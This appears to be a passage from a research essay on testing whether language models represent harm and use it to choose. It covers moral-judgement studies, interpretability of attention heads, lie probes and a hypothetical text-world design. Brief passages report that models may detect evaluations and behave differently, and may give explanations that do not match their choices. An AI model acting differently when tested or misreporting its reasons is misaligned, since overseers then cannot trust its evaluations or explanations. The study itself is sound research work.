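The last row shows the researchers' own probe. Its training included questions where the model had been told to give the wrong answer, which separated truth from obedience and likelihood, so its perfect scores in the last three columns are unsurprising. Its success with role-play is more impressive. Other properties that correlate with truth probably still need to be separated from it. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the three extra tests but scored 0.17 with the same role-play instructions.

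Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as true if it is true in the real world, even when the character lives in a fictional one. That makes sense for catching falsehoods that might mislead a user. But in a story where a liquid heals, a probe that doesn't account for the story will give the wrong reading. Researchers have to decide in advance whether a concept should follow the real facts or the story's.

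### Moral judgements under changed facts, wording and norms

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, changed a few words in each of 30 short moral scenarios to greatly alter its meaning. They asked 374 people and four language models to rate the behaviour from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

| Original → altered scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
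|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour → mosquito | −2.4 → 1.2 | −3.5 → −3.3 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.99 with people's on the original scenarios, but only 0.53 on the altered ones. The alterations moved the average rating by 2.20 points for people, 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B. A model can evidently agree with people almost perfectly on familiar cases and still fail to account for facts that change people's judgments.

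Some of the altered scenarios are very odd, such as a man who stops his wife from "leaving earth or interacting with aliens". People's average rating for this scenario was close to zero, so part of the shift in their ratings may reflect confusion rather than moral judgement. The study also had no comprehension check, and a model may have read "shave" as a typing error for "shame", although the instructions warned that strange words were not mistakes. The models are old, and GPT-4o-mini was small even for its time, so these results are weak evidence of how current models would do.

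The test could also vary subtler facts. *MoCa* (2023) lists several that affect people's judgements, including whether a harm is a means or a side effect and whether it would have happened anyway.

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested the opposite case, in which the verdict should stay the same. They rewrote 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the models' verdicts. That is about the rate expected by chance, since verdicts changed 4–13% of the time when the models judged the same text again. Changing the point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts.

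The larger figure is probably not all due to error, because a story told by a person accused of bad behaviour gives readers some reason for suspicion that a neutral summary doesn't. The effect of the question format is harder to excuse. Asking for the explanation before the verdict, or moving the instructions, left only 67.6% agreement between the structured formats. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) proposes another useful change of wording, adding emotional material with no morally relevant facts.

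The evidence on stated norms mostly concerns what models know about real societies. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that models predict such norms better than individual people do. *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023) emphasises that this is a different skill from judging what is right. A model could describe a cruel society's norms perfectly without accepting them, or accept whatever norms it reads about. None of these studies varies facts, norms and wording together, so they can't be used to measure how often a model confuses the three.

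### Is there a separate moral mechanism?

Liga and colleagues examined the internals of 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and others that differ in prudence, manners, taste or quality of evidence. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227 of them. They then copied the output of individual attention heads from one phrase in a pair to the other and measured how much the model's verdict changed.

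The attention heads that mattered most for moral verdicts mattered about as much for the other norms. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on the other pairs when the prompt ended in "morally", and 0.90 times without that word. Removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour by 37–39% in a separate set of scenarios, compared with 1–3% for random heads. So the models use these heads to evaluate conduct, whether or not the prompt includes the word "morally".

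The researchers had also used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into recurring patterns, to find apparently moral features. But most of these responded much more to words like "morally" than to what the phrase was about.

The models still distinguished between kinds of norm. When the researchers removed the direction for the moral category, the preference for the better moral option fell by 2–11% in seven of the eight models tested. Moral content therefore has a small influence of its own, in addition to that of a general mechanism for judging things as good or bad. A researcher who edits a network's concept of "harm" needs to check that the edit doesn't also change its judgments of bad manners or ugly paintings.

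### An illustrative test of "harm" in a text world

The following design and its numbers are hypothetical. A model plays a text game in which a worker has to empty a jar as quickly as possible. A man sitting beside the jar has asked for something to heal his wounded hand. The worker can pour the liquid over the man's hand, which takes one step, or carry the jar to a drain, which takes four.

The world has two liquids, venom and balm. In half the games, venom burns skin and balm heals it. In the other half, venom heals and balm burns. The introduction always describes both liquids, so it always contains the words "burns" and "heals", and a probe can't find the answer by counting words. The jar holds one of the two, which gives four combinations:

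| | The liquid burns | The liquid heals |
|---|---|---|
| Jar of venom | Name and outcome agree | Conflict |
| Jar of balm | Conflict | Name and outcome agree |

A full test would use many other substances and kinds of harm. In half the games, the village council would also declare that it is good to burn strangers. In separate control games, the council would declare that a harmless custom is rude, which should change the model's judgement of what is rude in the village. If it doesn't, the model may be ignoring declarations, and its resistance to the cruel one would mean little.

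The researcher then takes five measurements:

1. **Comprehension.** In a separate conversation, the model says what each liquid does and what the council approves of.
2. **Answer.** The model says whether pouring the liquid would harm the man, and whether it would be wrong.
3. **Action.** The model chooses between the hand and the drain, without any mention of harm in its instructions.
4. **Probe.** A probe trained on other substances reads "harm" from the activity just before the model chooses. Its training data must also include conflict cases, and it needs control labels like those for the chess probes.
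5. **Intervention.** The researcher adds or removes the probe's direction and checks whether the answer and the action change. Random directions of the same strength, and a direction for rudeness, serve as comparisons.

Suppose the model says that pouring would harm the man in 98% of games with burning venom, 80% with burning balm, 30% with healing venom and 2% with healing balm. The effect of the outcome is the average difference between burning and healing:

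½[(98 − 30) + (80 − 2)] = 73 percentage points.

The effect of the name is ½[(98 − 80) + (30 − 2)] = 23 points. A model that tracked harm perfectly would score 100 and 0, and one that used only the name would score 0 and 100.

If the model passes the comprehension check, the other measurements could form these patterns:

| Answer follows | Action follows | Probe follows | Effect of editing the probe's direction | Likely meaning |
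|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Outcome | Outcome | Changes both as predicted | The model tracks this kind of harm and uses it to choose |
| Outcome | Speed only | Outcome | Changes the answer only | The model represents harm, but harm doesn't affect its choice here |
| Outcome | Outcome | Name | Little | The probe learned a correlate, and the model may represent harm elsewhere |
| Name | Name | Outcome | Little | The model has the information but judges by habit |
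| Name | Name | Name | Changes both | The model uses a correlate of harm |
| Council's view | Council's view | Outcome | Varies | The model knows what happens but adopts the stated norm |

The second and fourth rows resemble the atomic chess moves that models refuted and then played. In the last row, the model may have assumed that the game required it to play a villager, so a follow-up could ask it to answer as itself.

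### Who decides the right answer?

Researchers can use a chess engine to score moves under new rules, but they have no equivalent for moral judgements. The text world partly avoids this problem by using harms that follow from the facts, since almost everyone agrees that it is bad to burn an unwilling person's hand. Researchers can also compare two versions of a case instead of grading each verdict. They don't need to know exactly how wrong an act is to know that it is worse when the liquid burns skin.

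People's disagreements limit this approach. Schröder and colleagues' participants rated the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners −1.4 on average on a scale from −4 to 4, but the standard deviation was 2.9, so the average can't be treated as a correct answer. Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five raters agreed on the better option and on whether it concerned morality. This makes the labels reliable but restricts such a test to easy cases.

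People and models can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) asked people and models about whistleblowers. The models' moral judgements broadly resembled people's, but the models attributed more helpful and less hostile motives to the whistleblowers than people did. A test in a text world should therefore include questions about the facts and motives as well as the verdict.

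A model may also detect that a story about healing venom is a test, and behave differently than it would elsewhere. Models can often detect when they are being evaluated, according to work cited in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (2026). Researchers could reduce this problem by using conflict cases from real life, such as a surgeon cutting open a patient's chest or a programmer killing a process, which are less obviously artificial. But a model has seen many of these cases in training and may have memorised the right response. Using both kinds would help, because if a model does well on the invented cases and badly on the realistic ones, one possible reason is that it detected the test.

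### Knowing what is harmful and avoiding it

A model could answer every question about harm correctly and still cause harm. For this reason, avoiding harm in the text world takes more effort, as the safe route to the drain takes three extra steps.

Studies of refusal show that a model can detect harm in a request without refusing it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that a multilingual model detected harm in every language tested but refused more consistently in some languages than in others. The direction that separated harmful from harmless requests was nearly at right angles to the change in activity that accompanied a refusal, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 in any layer. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about languages with little training data.

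These results are a good reason to measure the action separately. But a low cosine similarity doesn't prove that detection has no effect on refusal, because later layers can turn activity in one direction into activity in another. Testing whether they do requires an intervention, and even a successful one would be evidence only about refusal, which is just one way of avoiding harm.

A model's explanations can also fail to match its choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified models' moral arguments using Kohlberg's stages, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Some models gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices. An eloquent explanation of why burning people is wrong is therefore weak evidence about which route a model will take.

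### When the concept itself stops fitting

The text world changes which liquid burns, but the man still has a hand that can burn, and the concept of harm still applies to him. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, is concerned with harder cases. He calls it "model splintering" when an agent's picture of the world changes so much that the features it used to define its goals no longer fit.

For example, an agent might learn to make people happy in a world where happiness, smiling, certain hormones and people's own reports nearly always go together. If a new drug produces smiles without happiness, the agent has to work out which of these features mattered. It could observe that the drug breaks the correlation, but it couldn't learn from observation alone which feature to value.

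Concepts that serve only to predict things are easier to replace than value concepts. Scientists refined the concept of heat and abandoned the idea of a special life force, and their predictions improved. An agent that is supposed to prevent suffering can't drop the concept of suffering just because its new theory of the brain has no such term. It has to find out what the old concept corresponds to in the new theory.

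*Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* argues that even factual concepts can depend on values in this way. The post discusses a proposal to train an AI to answer neutral questions, such as whether a diamond is still on its pedestal, and leave the value judgements to people. The argument runs as follows:

1. The training data contains only neutral questions about fairly normal situations.
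2. In a sufficiently strange situation, people would revise their concepts.
3. How they revise them depends on what they care about.
4. The data doesn't contain that information, so an AI can't learn from it how people would extend their concepts.

Suppose someone makes a perfect copy of a person's mind and then deletes the original. People who care about bodily survival may apply the word "death" to this case differently from people who care about memories and relationships. Examples of ordinary deaths wouldn't settle whether the person has died, even though that sounds like a factual question.

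The argument is plausible, especially the third step, but the post doesn't prove it. The first step doesn't describe language models, whose training text is full of people's values and arguments about strange cases. A model might therefore predict quite well how people would extend a concept, but there would be no single answer to predict where people with different values would extend it differently.

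Splintering also limits what a rule variant can test. Researchers can check whether a model accounts for a rule change that makes venom heal, because they know the right answer in advance. To test a model on the case of the deleted original, they would first have to agree on what counts as harm.
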